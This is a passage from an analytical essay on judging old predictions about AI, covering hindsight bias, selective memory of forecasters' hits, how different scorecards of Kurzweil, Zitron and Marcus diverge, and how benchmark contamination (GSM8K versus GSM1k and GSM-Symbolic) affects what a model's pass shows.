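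Outcomes come to seem inevitable ("It had to happen") when people can explain them. According to Roese and Vohs, the better the story that explains an outcome, the stronger the bias, and even a surprising outcome seems inevitable once people have a satisfying explanation. The recent history of AI has a very simple story, that developers trained bigger models on more text and the models got better. This story leaves out the other things developers had to get right, and it makes anyone who doubted in 2021 that a model would soon solve school word problems seem to have ignored the obvious. But when Cobbe and colleagues extrapolated from size that year, they estimated that it would take a model with 10^16 parameters, which nobody was about to build.

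Pictures can strengthen the effect. In one experiment that Roese and Vohs report, people who watched a computer animation of a road accident showed more than twice as much hindsight bias as people who read a text with a diagram. A chart with a smooth line through five years of rising benchmark scores might similarly make readers think the rise was obvious from the start, though this is a guess.

Foreseeability ("I knew it would happen") concerns a person's own ability to predict an outcome. People who had some control over a bad outcome tend to say they could never have seen it coming, while bystanders tend to say they did. After Benjamin Netanyahu lost the 1999 Israeli election, his disappointed supporters showed more hindsight bias than his opponents. Most commentators on AI are bystanders, so they may be prone to say they saw a bad outcome coming.

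This level matters most for interpretive defaults. In another experiment that Roese and Vohs describe, people watched a video about a couple, learned that one of the two had had an affair and guessed which. Participants who were told they had guessed correctly were more likely to report that they had watched closely and found the judgment easy, and they later rated themselves as better at understanding people in general. Similarly, someone whose hunch about one language model comes true may decide that they are good at reading language models, and trust their default more than one correct guess justifies.

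Roese and Vohs accept that hindsight is useful for deciding what to do next, but think it is a mistake to use it to grade decisions that people made without it. A sceptic can therefore drop the deflationary default in 2026 because of what models have done since 2021, without conceding that she should have dropped it in 2021.

### Right, but too early

The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that political experts misremembered their forecasts and excused their misses. They would say that the event was merely late, or that their prediction had very nearly come true.

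Excuses like these can be true. Vitor's remark that he would have won his bet with a two-year term has the same form, and it is correct. Alexander could also correctly say that his prediction about DALL-E 3 was right about the direction and wrong about the model. But people rarely apply such corrections to their successes. A scorer who excuses one forecaster because an event came a year late should also deduct credit from another whose event came with a week to spare. The excuse is even easier to make when a forecast has no date, because an enthusiast can always say "not yet", and so can a sceptic who expects progress to stall.

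Roese and Vohs quote Tetlock's advice that humility about our past predictions "may be essential to cultivating realism" about what we can predict now.

### What helps

Warning people about hindsight bias does little to reduce it. *I knew it all along* recounts a 1977 experiment in which Fischhoff explained the bias to participants and told them to avoid it, but they still showed it.

The remedy with the best record is to make people explain how things could have turned out differently. Roese and Vohs describe a study in which doctors read a patient's symptoms and then learned the correct diagnosis. Doctors who also had to give one reason why each competing diagnosis might have been right showed less hindsight bias than the others, though they still showed some. To score a 2021 claim that models would not soon solve school word problems, one might first write down how the claim could have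 come true. For example, the gains from larger models could have flattened out, or training could have become too expensive.

Thinking of two reasons the outcome could have been different works better than thinking of ten. When people struggle to come up with many alternatives, they take the difficulty as a sign that the alternatives were implausible, and their hindsight bias grows. Roese and Vohs recommend no more than two or three reasons.

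They call this method consistently effective, but Guilbault and colleagues found that studies that tried to reduce the bias did not show smaller effects. The findings may conflict because Guilbault and colleagues averaged good remedies with useless ones such as warnings. Even so, a scorer who has written down two reasons should still expect some bias.

Expertise also helps only sometimes. In a batting simulator, expert baseball players remembered their predictions of where the ball would land better than novices did. Roese and Vohs conclude that expertise helps where feedback is clear and frequent, as it is for weather forecasters and chess players, but not for political experts, who rarely get clear evidence that they were wrong. People who study AI get frequent feedback, with new benchmark scores every few weeks, but those scores seldom settle whether a model reasons.

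The bias also grows with time, so it helps to judge a claim soon after the outcome. Scorecards that go back five years rely on judgments made long after the outcome.

A written record corrects for distorted memory, but the scorer still reads it knowing what happened. Scientists often preregister a study, publishing their predictions before they collect the data, and one common reason is to guard against hindsight bias. Rubin's *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias* quotes a 2026 paper by Blank and colleagues, who object that researchers have taken for granted that they have hindsight bias about their own predictions and need preregistration to protect them from it. Even if this objection is right, a dated record would still let other people check what a forecaster predicted.

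A scorer who does not know the outcome would avoid much of the hindsight bias. Such people are hard to find for famous claims about AI, so it is tempting to have a machine do the scoring.

### Can a language model do the scoring?

People already use language models to judge old claims, including those of Gary Marcus. A model is cheap to run and can read everything an author has published. If its training data ended before the outcome, it might also be able to judge the claims without knowing what happened.

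*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes how later information leaks into backtests, in which researchers ask a model to forecast events that have already happened using only what people knew at some earlier date. A model judging whether a claim was reasonable in 2021 must also rely only on what people knew then, so the same leaks probably affect scorers as well as forecasters.

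The first thing to check is what the model learned in training. Developers publish a cutoff date to warn users that later information is unreliable, so a model may still know about some later events. Paleka and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 by asking when President Biden had met Xi Jinping that year. It replied that there was no public record of a specific meeting. When they added an instruction saying that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They admit that this might have been a lucky guess, since newspapers had discussed a possible visit in October. Even so, a model's claim not to know something is poor evidence that it doesn't.

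A developer's standing instructions to a model can also give it information from after its training cutoff. The instructions for Anthropic's Claude reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, though the model's stated cutoff was November 2024. Paleka and colleagues regard a model's release date as the only strict limit on what its training can have included. A model released in 2022 therefore cannot have learned in training how a claim about 2025 turned out, but it may be too weak to understand the claim.

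Giving the model a search engine creates another leak, even if the researchers restrict it to old pages. Paleka and colleagues searched for the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo among pages from January to September 2024, and found one dated 14 January that highlighted the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which the Nobel committee didn't announce until October. Website owners update pages without changing the date. Even unaltered pages can mislead, because today's search engine ranks them. A search for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018 prominently returned the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only with the pandemic. A search for essays about language models from 2021 probably also favours the ones that later events made famous.

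Researchers can limit the search to sources with reliable dates or keep their own archive of old pages. They can also use a simple word-matching search, which isn't trained on later events but gives worse results. Deleting every page that mentions later events is less satisfactory, because the original version of a deleted page may have contained evidence for a different outcome.

The choice of questions can leak the answers. Suppose a question written in 2021 asks whether Queen Elizabeth will live to be 100, an age she would have reached in 2026. A model that knows it is being tested in 2025 can infer that the answer is no, because the test includes only settled questions and a yes could not have been settled yet. Paleka and colleagues found that the answers to at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset and at least 10% in another could be inferred this way.

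People who score claims about AI face the same problem. Litt's bet that AI tools will not write first-rate mathematics papers by 2030 can be settled before 2030 only if he loses, so a scorecard drawn up in 2028 from settled claims alone will either count the bet as a loss or leave it out. Claims with no deadline have this problem permanently, because a claim that a model will never do something can only be proved wrong, while a claim that it will do it one day can only be proved right. A list of settled claims will therefore be unfair to sceptics and generous to enthusiasts. Paleka and colleagues recommend including only questions for which every possible answer could be checked by the time of the test, and this rule works just as well for scorecards.

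Questions written after an event can also give away the answer. Some researchers generate them from news reports, which mostly cover things that happened. One such dataset asks whether a body would turn up in a trash can on one particular block of a Detroit street during a few days of November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Even weak classifiers scored over 80% on that dataset's yes-or-no questions by exploiting such clues. Scoring a sceptic's 2021 essay against ARC-AGI-3 carries a similar risk, because the benchmark did not exist then and the essay may have been about something else. The comparison is fairer if the sceptic made a general claim, such as that no language model could learn the rules of an unfamiliar game.

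Paleka and colleagues claim that these leaks make the results hard to trust, not that they have proved the leaks raised anyone's results. A separate question is whether a model that grades old claims also has hindsight bias, meaning that it finds an outcome more predictable because it has just read about it. Fischhoff's design would suit this question well. Researchers could give a model the same old claim several times, sometimes with a sentence about how things turned out and sometimes without, and check whether the grade changed. They would need obscure claims, because a model that had learned the outcome in training could not grade the claim without that knowledge.

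## Which old claims are remembered, and what does that do to the score?

Even a judge with no hindsight bias can mark only the claims it is given. In most arguments about AI, these are the claims somebody remembers, and people don't remember a commentator's hits and misses equally well. A scorer may therefore quote each remembered claim word for word, mark it correctly, and still get a badly wrong total.

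### Memory as a biased sample

The denominator of a record is the full set of claims, both remembered and forgotten. If a scorer drew twenty claims from that set at random, hits and misses would have the same chance of selection, so the share of hits in the sample would be a fair estimate of the share in the full set. Remembered claims are not a random sample, because hits and misses have different chances of being remembered.

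Suppose Anna and Ben each make 50 claims about language models. Anna gets 30 right and Ben gets 20. Years later, people remember half of the correct claims but only one in ten of the wrong ones.

| | Right | Wrong | True record | Hits recalled | Misses recalled | Remembered record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 30 | 20 | 60% | 15 | 2 | 88% |
| Ben | 20 | 30 | 40% | 10 | 3 | 77% |

Ben was wrong more often than right, but his remembered record makes him look like an expert and cuts Anna's lead from 20 points to 11. Remembering more claims doesn't help if people still favour hits over misses by the same ratio. If they recalled every hit and one miss in five, Anna's remembered record would still be 88% and Ben's 77%.

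Selective recall multiplies the ratio of hits to misses by the ratio of their recall rates. Here people recall 50% of hits and 10% of misses, so the ratio grows fivefold. Anna's ratio rises from 3:2 to 15:2, and Ben's from 2:3 to 10:3. A commentator who was right one time in six would seem to have been right half the time.

Critics make the opposite error. If they recall half of Anna's misses and a tenth of her hits, they remember 10 misses and 3 hits, and her record looks like 23%. Someone who admires Ben and dislikes Anna could then compare his 77% with her 23% and conclude that he is a much better judge, without misquoting anybody.

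People who make many claims also gain. Someone who made 500 claims and got only 100 right would have 50 remembered hits, more than three times as many as Anna.

### When a hit is a bad sign

Selective recall does more harm because the hits people remember may not be good evidence of skill. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, Denrell and Fang (2010) argue that the most impressive hits, correct predictions of extreme events such as a product becoming a huge success, may be evidence of poor judgement.

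Their argument starts from the rarity of such events. According to *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, a summary from NYU Stern, where Christina Fang works, forecasters who take all the available information into account are less likely to predict something extreme than those who overreact to a striking piece of evidence. Most of the extreme predictions from those who overreact fail, but when something extreme does happen, they are the ones who predicted it.

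Suppose that inflation jumps in 5 quarters out of 100. A warning sign appears before 4 of the 5 jumps, but it also appears in 19 of the 95 quiet quarters. A jump therefore follows the sign 4 times out of 23, or 17% of the time. A careful forecaster who knows this never predicts a jump, and she is right in 95 quarters. An excitable forecaster predicts a jump whenever he sees the sign. He catches 4 jumps, misses 1 and raises 19 false alarms, so he is right in 80 quarters. If all forecasters are like one of these two, anyone who has ever correctly predicted a jump is the less accurate kind.

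Selective memory makes this worse, because people who remember only the dramatic quarters will judge both forecasters on the five jumps. The excitable one then scores four out of five and the careful one scores zero.

The argument depends on the evidence being weak. If the sign had appeared in only one quiet quarter, a jump would have followed it 4 times out of 5, and the careful forecaster would have predicted jumps too. So an extreme prediction can be good judgement when strong evidence supports it.

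Denrell and Fang tested the idea on forecasts of interest rates and inflation that professional economists had given to the Wall Street Journal. Denrell (2013) reports in *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* that the analyst who correctly called the most extreme outcomes (six) had the worst overall record. This analyst's forecasts were off by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the other analysts. The most accurate forecaster in the final period was Sung Won Sohn, one of the few who had expected high inflation. He credited a visit to a Californian jeans maker that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. In the previous two periods, he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

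Part of this result follows almost directly from averaging the errors, because someone who often forecasts extremes will miss by a long way when he is wrong, and those misses raise his average. Daily Speculations, a blog about financial markets, also objected that the data ran only from mid-2002 to mid-2005. A forecaster who always expects trouble looks foolish in quiet years, and three years may be too short to show whether he is useful in bad ones.

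*Predicting the Next Big Thing* also reports two laboratory experiments with results that fit the model. Denrell summarizes the laboratory work as showing that people who make wild but successful bets are on average the worst predictors, though others remember them for their hits. He also says that personality seems to explain the wild predictions in the laboratory, while television pundits have an extra reason to make them, because outrageous forecasts attract viewers.

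### One famous call

The inventor and technology enthusiast Ray Kurzweil famously predicted, in a book he wrote in the 1980s, that a computer would defeat the world chess champion by 1998, and IBM's Deep Blue did it in 1997. In 2001 he also predicted that within ten years life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year, which did not happen. Both forecasts came from his belief that technology improves exponentially, so the chess result alone is a poor guide to the reliability of forecasts based on that belief.

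A sceptic can benefit in the same way. If a large AI company failed, people would remember that Ed Zitron, a writer who has repeatedly forecast such collapses, had predicted it. Fewer would remember that he called Meta a dying company in November 2024, although its revenue grew by 22% both that year and the next.

An enthusiast could fairly reply that Denrell and Fang's argument does not apply to her, because big advances in AI have not been rare. Suppose that inflation jumped in 40 quarters out of 100, and that the warning sign appeared before 32 of the jumps and in 12 of the quiet quarters. A jump would then follow the sign 73% of the time, so the careful forecaster would predict one too, and a correct prediction would no longer distinguish the two forecasters. So before counting a successful prediction of rapid progress against the person who made it, we need to know how unusual the advance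 was and how good the evidence for it was at the time. Hindsight makes both hard to judge. The same applies to a correct prediction that progress would stall.

One person can also make more than one famous correct prediction by luck. If 1,000 people each made two independent predictions, each with a 5% chance of coming true, about two or three people would get both right by chance. Denrell thinks even two successful bold predictions are more likely to be a fluke than a sign of skill.

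Cautious people fare worse from selective memory. Denrell suggests that it was probably sensible to think Elvis or the Beatles unlikely to succeed, since most singers with similar prospects did not become stars. People dug up those predictions because they turned out to be wrong, and ignored the equally cautious, correct predictions about singers who failed.

### One forecaster, several scores

Listing every claim removes selective memory. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) scored all 147 forecasts for 2009 that he had made in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He marked 115 as entirely correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partly correct and 3 as wrong, so 86% were correct or essentially correct by his own count. He complained that critics showed selection bias, and cited one who had listed three accurate predictions and five false ones. He was right to object, because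 eight claims picked by a critic are weak evidence of how accurate all 147 were.

The 86% figure became famous. Kurzweil repeated it to Fortune (2017), giving self-driving cars by 2009 as an example of a miss. Peter Diamandis, his co-founder at Singularity University, repeated it too. But other scorers have reached very different totals.

Kurzweil had given himself an even better result on a shorter list of predictions from the same book. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reports that he called 89 of the 108 entirely correct and another 13 essentially correct. For Stuart Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil*, published in 2013, outside raters judged the forecasts for 2009. Dan Luu, a programmer, scored a different list in his 2022 review of well-known futurists' records.

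| Scorer | Forecasts scored | Share credited |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, shorter list | 108, for 2009 | 94% |
| Kurzweil, 2010 | 147, for 2009 | 86% |
| Two groups of raters in *Assessing Kurzweil* | 172, for 2009 | 42% and 30% |
| Luu | 59, for various years | 7% |

The 86% and 7% scores for Kurzweil's predictions are for different sets of predictions, though people often compare them as if they were for the same one. Luu himself wrote in 2026 that the 7% was for the exact predictions that had supposedly scored 86%, but his 2022 review shows otherwise. In that review he scored Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions, because Diamandis had linked to it when repeating the 86%. Four of the 59 predictions Luu rated came true, or seven of 62 counting some arguable cases. Luu noted that the list left out several of Kurzweil's claims, including the correct one about chess and the failed ones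 about life expectancy.

*Assessing Kurzweil* gives a closer comparison, because its raters judged the same book's forecasts for the same year. It calls Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster with "very poor self-assessment", and argues that even 30% is much better than chance, since the forecasts weren't yes-or-no questions. Luu thought the ratings were too sparse to support much of a conclusion. Eight raters gave 506 ratings, about three for each forecast, and only Armstrong rated them all.

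Some of the gap between Kurzweil's scores and his raters' arises because "essentially correct" includes late forecasts that he expected to come true within a few years. He had forecast a supercomputer of 20 petaflops (20 quadrillion operations per second) by 2009, and IBM planned to start running one in 2012. Kurzweil argued that his critics had said he would be out by decades or for ever, not by a few years. This is a reasonable defence of his general outlook, but the forecast would still have been wrong for someone who planned to buy the computer in 2009.

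Kurzweil also interpreted his own predictions generously. He had predicted that most portable computers would have no keyboards, and he marked this correct by counting music players and cameras as computers. He cited a jacket with 18 hidden pockets for gadgets as evidence that computers were now commonly "embedded in clothing and jewelry".

How a scorer divides a text into claims matters as much as how he reads it. Kurzweil's first seven entries all describe the spread of small portable computers, including claims that people mostly use them, that they are thinner and that they come as jewellery. He counted all seven as correct or essentially correct, so a single trend gave him seven hits. If the trend had failed, he would have had several misses. Because the seven claims depend on the same trend, they test a forecaster little more than one claim would.

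Dividing claims can also raise a score without any change in the facts. Suppose a book contains ten forecasts with three parts each, and each part has an independent 70% chance of being true. A scorer who marks the thirty parts separately will give the book about 70%, while one who counts a forecast as correct only if all three parts are true will give it about 34%.

The way ratings are combined can also change the share of forecasts counted as true. Luu describes a follow-up in which volunteers rated 105 of Kurzweil's forecasts for 2019 from 1 (true) to 5 (false). About 12% of individual ratings were "true", but only 3 forecasts (3%) had an average that rounded to 1. The 12% figure gives more weight to forecasts that more people rated, while averaging pulls disputed forecasts towards the middle, so few can count as clearly true or clearly false.

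### When early counts as wrong

The *State of AI Report*, an annual review of the field, ends each issue with predictions for the next twelve months and scores them in the following issue. State of AI Report (2026) gives its record as 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses, from 69 forecasts made between 2018 and 2025. That is a success rate of 48% if only full hits count, or 57% if each partial counts as half.

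These 69 forecasts are all of the 78 the report has published except the nine still open, so they were not selected from memory. The report does not edit a forecast's wording after publishing it, and a reader who disagrees with a verdict can look up the forecast and the reason for its mark. However, the report marks its own forecasts, and it warns readers to treat the partial marks with suspicion.

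In some years, the score depends heavily on how partials are counted. The ten forecasts from 2025 produced 2 hits, 5 partials and 3 misses, so the score for that year is 20% if a partial counts for nothing, 45% if it counts as half a hit and 70% if it counts as a full hit. Counting partials in full would raise the score for the whole record to 67%.

Unlike Kurzweil, the report marks a prediction as a miss if it comes true late. In 2018 it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. It marked this wrong in 2019, although chips were at the centre of American export controls by 2022. It also marked wrong a 2023 prediction that somebody would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model, which later came true. Under Kurzweil's rule both would probably count as essentially correct. Counting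 those two and all the partials as hits would give the report 48 out of 69, or 70%.

So the report's 48% doesn't show that its authors are worse forecasters than Kurzweil. Their forecasts may also have been harder. They say that most of their predictions concern unlikely events, such as the collapse of a particular acquisition, and that forecasting nothing unusual "would score well and say nothing". Some comparisons within the record are possible, because the same people marked every forecast by the same rules. In an analysis of the forecasts from 2018 to 2024, with half credit for partly correct ones, those about industry scored 75% and those about investment scored 38%. But only ten were about industry and four about investment, and changing one investment verdict from miss to hit would raise that score to 63%.

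### What the scorer leaves out

Most commentators never publish a list of their predictions, so somebody else has to make one. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Luu made one for Zitron, whom he describes as the most widely cited AI sceptic he had seen. Luu had seen a screenshot of a Reddit post mocking Zitron's predictions, and he suspected that the poster, who belonged to a forum for people who want AI to progress faster, might have picked the worst ones. He asked ChatGPT for a list that did not favour correct or incorrect predictions, then read or skimmed the posts it linked to. He corrected some of ChatGPT's readings and removed predictions that were unfalsifiable or almost certain to come true.

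This last step can change whether a claim counts as a miss, a hit or nothing. For example, the Reddit user recorded a miss for Zitron's claim that OpenAI would collapse within 12 to 24 months. According to Luu, Zitron had written that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money. It raised the money, so the claim as written came true. Luu left it out because a company that spends more than it earns has to do one or the other.

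Luu had good reason to remove it, but a rule that removes safe claims usually removes correct predictions. The resulting percentage describes Zitron's bolder predictions rather than everything he predicted. Luu's other exclusions may have helped Zitron. Luu did not score false statements about the present, such as the January 2026 claim that models were basically the same as a year earlier. Zitron also began to make fewer dated predictions after deciding that dates were not very useful, so the scorecard mostly covers his earlier predictions.

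Luu concludes that Zitron was wrong on "roughly everything". The individual cases are hard to dispute. For example, Zitron said that Google's target of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot was so unrealistic that Google's chief executive should lose his job, but Gemini reached 750 million. The number of misses is harder to determine because Luu found Zitron very repetitive. If someone writes in forty posts that AI has stopped improving, that could count as one mistake or forty.

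Zitron's critics and admirers may also know only his boldest claims. Luu quotes the security researcher Michał Zalewski, who thinks commentators build an audience with crisp, strong positions and get little reaction to nuanced ones. If he is right, selection begins with which claims draw a reaction, before anyone has forgotten any of them.

A scorecard for Gary Marcus tries to include everything. In March 2026 davegoldblatt, a user of the code-sharing site GitHub, published a dataset of 2,218 claims from the 474 posts Marcus had written on Substack since May 2022. Its main finding is that Marcus was right more often than wrong on the claims that could be checked. Language models gave all the verdicts, and no human verified them. davegoldblatt has acknowledged that using a language model to judge claims about language models is circular, but says that two separate scoring procedures, one using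 Claude and the other ChatGPT, agreed on the clearest groups of claims. That agreement is somewhat reassuring, though models trained on similar text can make the same mistakes.

The dataset deals with selective memory better than any other scorecard of sceptics, but it gives small and large claims the same weight. A post that correctly reports four chatbot blunders and then wrongly concludes that the AI industry will collapse within a year would score 80%. So would an enthusiast's post that correctly reports four new benchmark records and then wrongly announces that general AI will arrive by December, even though readers would remember both posts for their conclusions.

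### The reward for safe claims

Counting every claim equally rewards people who make safe ones. Suppose a commentator makes 20 bold claims and gets 5 right, a record of 25%. If she also makes 80 safe claims and gets 76 right, her score rises to 81%, although she is no better at predicting anything people disagree about.

In Luu's review of futurists, the economist Bryan Caplan scored 100%, mostly by making very conservative predictions and betting against people who had made rash ones. The software engineer Steve Yegge scored 50%, but Luu admired him because his predictions were well reasoned and often right about the general direction. Caplan's score is an achievement, because he was willing to bet and the people who took the other side were wrong. But it doesn't show that he would do better than Yegge at predicting the future of software.

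People sometimes excuse a low score by saying the forecaster was bold. Luu accepts this only if the hits were bold too. A person who gets seven safe claims right and every wild one wrong deserves no extra credit for the wild ones. Kurzweil's hits mostly weren't bold. The ones Luu found included the predictions that no giant economic collapse would stop growth and that cochlear implants, which help deaf people hear, would be in widespread use by 2019.

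Even when forecasters give probabilities, near-certain predictions can swamp a score without giving anyone a reason to trust the bold ones. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened, with 1 for an event that occurred and 0 for one that did not. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% to every question gives 0.25. Someone who is 99.9% sure of ten things and wrong about five of them scores about 0.5, which is terrible. If they add 990 nearly certain predictions at the same confidence, and all of them come true, their score falls to about 0.005, which is almost perfect. Luu makes a similar point about Zitron.

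Judges could rate how impressive each prediction was. Open Philanthropy describes a panel of eight experts that Richard Albright assembled to judge 100 technology forecasts from *The Year 2000*, a 1960s book. The experts worked independently, and their five-point scale separated "truly remarkable" predictions that had come true from merely good ones. The list was complete, and the author didn't grade his own predictions. But the judges already knew how the century had turned out, so hindsight may have made some correct predictions look unremarkable.

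Holden Karnofsky faced the same difficulty when he reviewed past futurists on his blog, Cold Takes. He found no clear numerical benchmark for good or bad accuracy, so he used his own judgement of how hard the predictions had been. One of the people who assessed Kurzweil preferred to leave trivial predictions in. *What are the most interesting and useful conclusions we can reasonably draw* discusses a forecast that local roads would still be conventional. The assessor wondered whether it seemed trivial only because intelligent roads had never arrived. Because such forecasts counted as true, the assessor advised readers to ignore the percentage of true predictions, except to compare it with the one Kurzweil had given himself.

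## What does it show when a later model passes a test that earlier ones failed?

A new model can come to pass a test that older models failed in several ways, and not all of them show that the sceptics were wrong, even if nobody disputes the pass. Yet many claims about AI are given a final mark as soon as a model passes. Someone who wrote that language models would never manage school mathematics is marked wrong, and anyone who disagreed is marked right.

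### Four explanations of a pass

Suppose a model from 2021 got the problem about Beth's cookies wrong and a model from 2026 gets it right. The newer model may have gained a capacity that the older one lacked, or it may have seen the problem and its answer in its training data. The older model may have been able to solve the problem all along, if the testers had given it a clearer prompt or more room for its working. Or the marking may have been at fault, for example because the older model wrote "six each" and the marking program accepted only "6".

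More than one of these explanations can be true of the same pair of results. Contamination is a reason to doubt the later pass, poor elicitation is a reason to doubt the earlier failure, and faulty marking can make either result wrong.

How a model is prompted and how its answers are marked can change its score more than years of progress do. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, tested dozens of models on GSM8K with two prompts, which differed in their worked examples and in the wording of the answer. The small mathematics model deepseek-math-7b-rl scored 18.7% with one prompt and 76.0% with the other. The marking program took the last number in each response, and it sometimes rejected correct answers in an unexpected format. Testing this model with the first prompt and its successor with the second would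 have shown a large gain, even if the two models were identical.

### How much a pass is worth

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, shows how much a possible leak matters. Suppose you think there is a 40% chance that the new model has the capacity. A model with the capacity passes the test 95% of the time. A model without it passes 80% of the time if the test items leaked into its training data and 5% of the time if they didn't. You have no idea whether they leaked, so you put the chance at 50%. A model without the capacity then passes with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.425.

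After a pass, the probability that the model has the capacity is

0.4 × 0.95 / (0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.425) = 0.38 / 0.635 ≈ 0.60.

So the pass has raised your estimate from 40% to 60%, which is hardly enough to settle an argument. By the same rule, it should also raise your probability of a leak from 50% to about 68%.

Now suppose somebody writes fresh items. A model with the capacity passes them 90% of the time, a little less often than it passes the old test because new items have had less checking, and a model without it passes them 5% of the time. A pass on the fresh items alone would raise the probability that the model has the capacity from 40% to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.03), or about 92%. If the model passed the old test and then failed the fresh one, the probability would drop to about 14%.

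I chose these numbers for illustration, but the same reasoning applies to other tests. A pass is evidence of capability to the extent that capable models pass more often than incapable ones. Here the capable model is 18 times as likely as the incapable one to pass the fresh test, but only 2.2 times as likely to pass the old one.

Failures can also be uninformative. If the set-up is so poor that a capable model fails 70% of the time and an incapable one 95%, a failure lowers the probability that the model is capable only from 40% to about 33%. With a good set-up, in which a capable model fails 5% of the time, the same failure would lower it to about 3%.

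### How test items leak

GSM8K has been online since 2021, and developers train their models on text from the internet. Many developers delete passages that share long runs of words with a known test, but this filter can miss translations and paraphrases. Some test-makers also add a canary string, a unique marker that lets developers find and remove the file. This works only if everyone who copies the test also copies the marker.

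A test can influence training even if none of its items leak. Zhang and colleagues suspect this happened with the model Math-Shepherd, which did much worse on new problems than on those in GSM8K but showed little sign of having seen the GSM8K problems. Its developers had trained a second program to judge its reasoning steps, and this program may have passed on information about the correct steps for GSM8K. Developers can also collect training material that resembles a popular test, or make several versions of a model and release the one that scores highest on it.

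Critics can also leak a test by publishing a failure, since they supply the problem and often the right answer. Marcus raised this objection to the bet on image prompts. He points out that any public prompt may end up in the training data, and that a developer with many subcontractors can produce many variations on it. When the next model then passes, someone counts the example against the critic.

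His evidence is that GPT-4o passed the old prompts and failed his new ones, but he had searched for new prompts that it would fail, so they were probably harder. He hasn't shown that any company trained on the old ones, and doing so wouldn't always be a trick. A developer who reads about a failure and corrects its general cause has improved the model, while one who adds 500 pictures of llamas with bells has probably improved only its pictures of llamas with bells. Testing the model on new prompts as hard as the old ones would show which had happened.

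### Writing the exam again

Zhang and colleagues, most of whom worked at the data company Scale AI, did this for GSM8K. They paid people to write new problems in the same style without using language models, and called the new set GSM1k. They kept 1,205 of the 2,108 draft problems. A second person had to reach the same answer without seeing the first person's, and the team discarded some problems so that the sizes of the answers matched GSM8K's.

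The comparison is fair only if the new problems are as hard as the old ones, and the team tested this in three ways. Given four old problems and one new one, people picked out the new one 21.83% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones. Two language models that came out before GSM8K's publication, or were trained on data from before it, did about equally well on both sets.

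| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | −8.0 |
| Math-Shepherd | 82.6% | 75.4% | −7.2 |
| Mistral Medium | 79.0% | 75.5% | −3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | −0.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% | +0.1 |
| GPT-4 | 91.1% | 92.3% | +1.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | +2.2 |

Some models had clearly gained from familiarity with the old test, but much less than if they had relied on memory alone. Even Yi-6B-Chat, which had the largest drop, scored four-fifths as high on unpublished problems as on the old test.

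The strongest models of 2024 lost almost no points. Their developers may have been more careful about leaks, or the models may have become good enough at this kind of arithmetic that leaks no longer mattered. Zhang and colleagues prefer the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only model in its family without a drop, and it would be odd for the company to clean the data for its largest model alone. The argument is sensible but rests on one company. The result also depends somewhat on the prompt. One version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro lost 0.5 points with the standard prompt and 3.5 with the other.

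In GSM-Symbolic, Mirzadeh and colleagues generated variants of problems from templates, which was cheaper than paying people to write new ones. For 21 of their 25 models, the score on the 100 original problems was more than one standard deviation from the average score on the variants. The original score was usually higher, as it would be if the original problems had leaked into the training data. Google's Gemma2-9B, for example, scored 87.0% on the originals and averaged 79.1% on the variants.

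However, 100 problems is a small sample. A model with a true success rate of 80% would often score 76% or 84% on it by luck. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated the score on the original problems as exact when they tested for significance. Ivanova and colleagues objected that this score was also an estimate and that a two-sample test was the right one. Mirzadeh and colleagues defended their method but accepted that their results are not statistically significant under those assumptions. GSM1k is better evidence because the comparison has more than 1,000 problems on each side.

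Variants can hide a leak or wrongly suggest one. A model that had memorised the steps of a leaked solution could apply them to new numbers, so its score might not drop. New numbers can also make the questions harder. GSM-Symbolic has slightly more three-digit answers than the original, although two of the models could add numbers of up to four digits almost perfectly.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also lengthened the problems by adding conditions, such as a third price band for a hotel phone call and then a discount on large bills. With two extra conditions, accuracy fell from 79.1% to 41.8% for the instruction-trained version of Gemma2-9B and from 94.9% to 88.0% for GPT-4o. OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the newest models in the comparison, scored 92.7% without the extra conditions and 94.0% with them. A leak of the original 100 problems would not teach a model to handle conditions they did not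 contain. So o1-preview's advantage over the weaker models looks like a gain in capacity, at least on problems of this kind.

### Searching for traces

New problems are expensive, so researchers also look for signs that a model saw the old ones in training. A model usually assigns higher probabilities to text it was trained on. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured the probability each model assigned to the GSM8K test problems, averaging the logarithm of the probability over the characters of each problem. Models that assigned higher probabilities tended to lose more accuracy on GSM1k, but the relationship was weak. The paper reports it as 0.36, in one place as a rank correlation and in another as the square of one.

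The exceptions are a reason not to read too much into such a test for any single model. Two versions of the same Mistral model gave the problems the lowest and highest probabilities, yet both lost about the same amount. The method also requires access to the model's probabilities, which many companies do not provide.

Searching the training data would be the most direct way to check for leaked test problems, but few developers publish theirs. The developers of Llemma, an open mathematics model, did publish it, and they found a very small number of GSM8K problems in it. Yet Llemma scored almost as well on the new problems, so finding a leak doesn't prove that it raised the score. A search for exact wording also misses paraphrases, so it can't rule out a leak.

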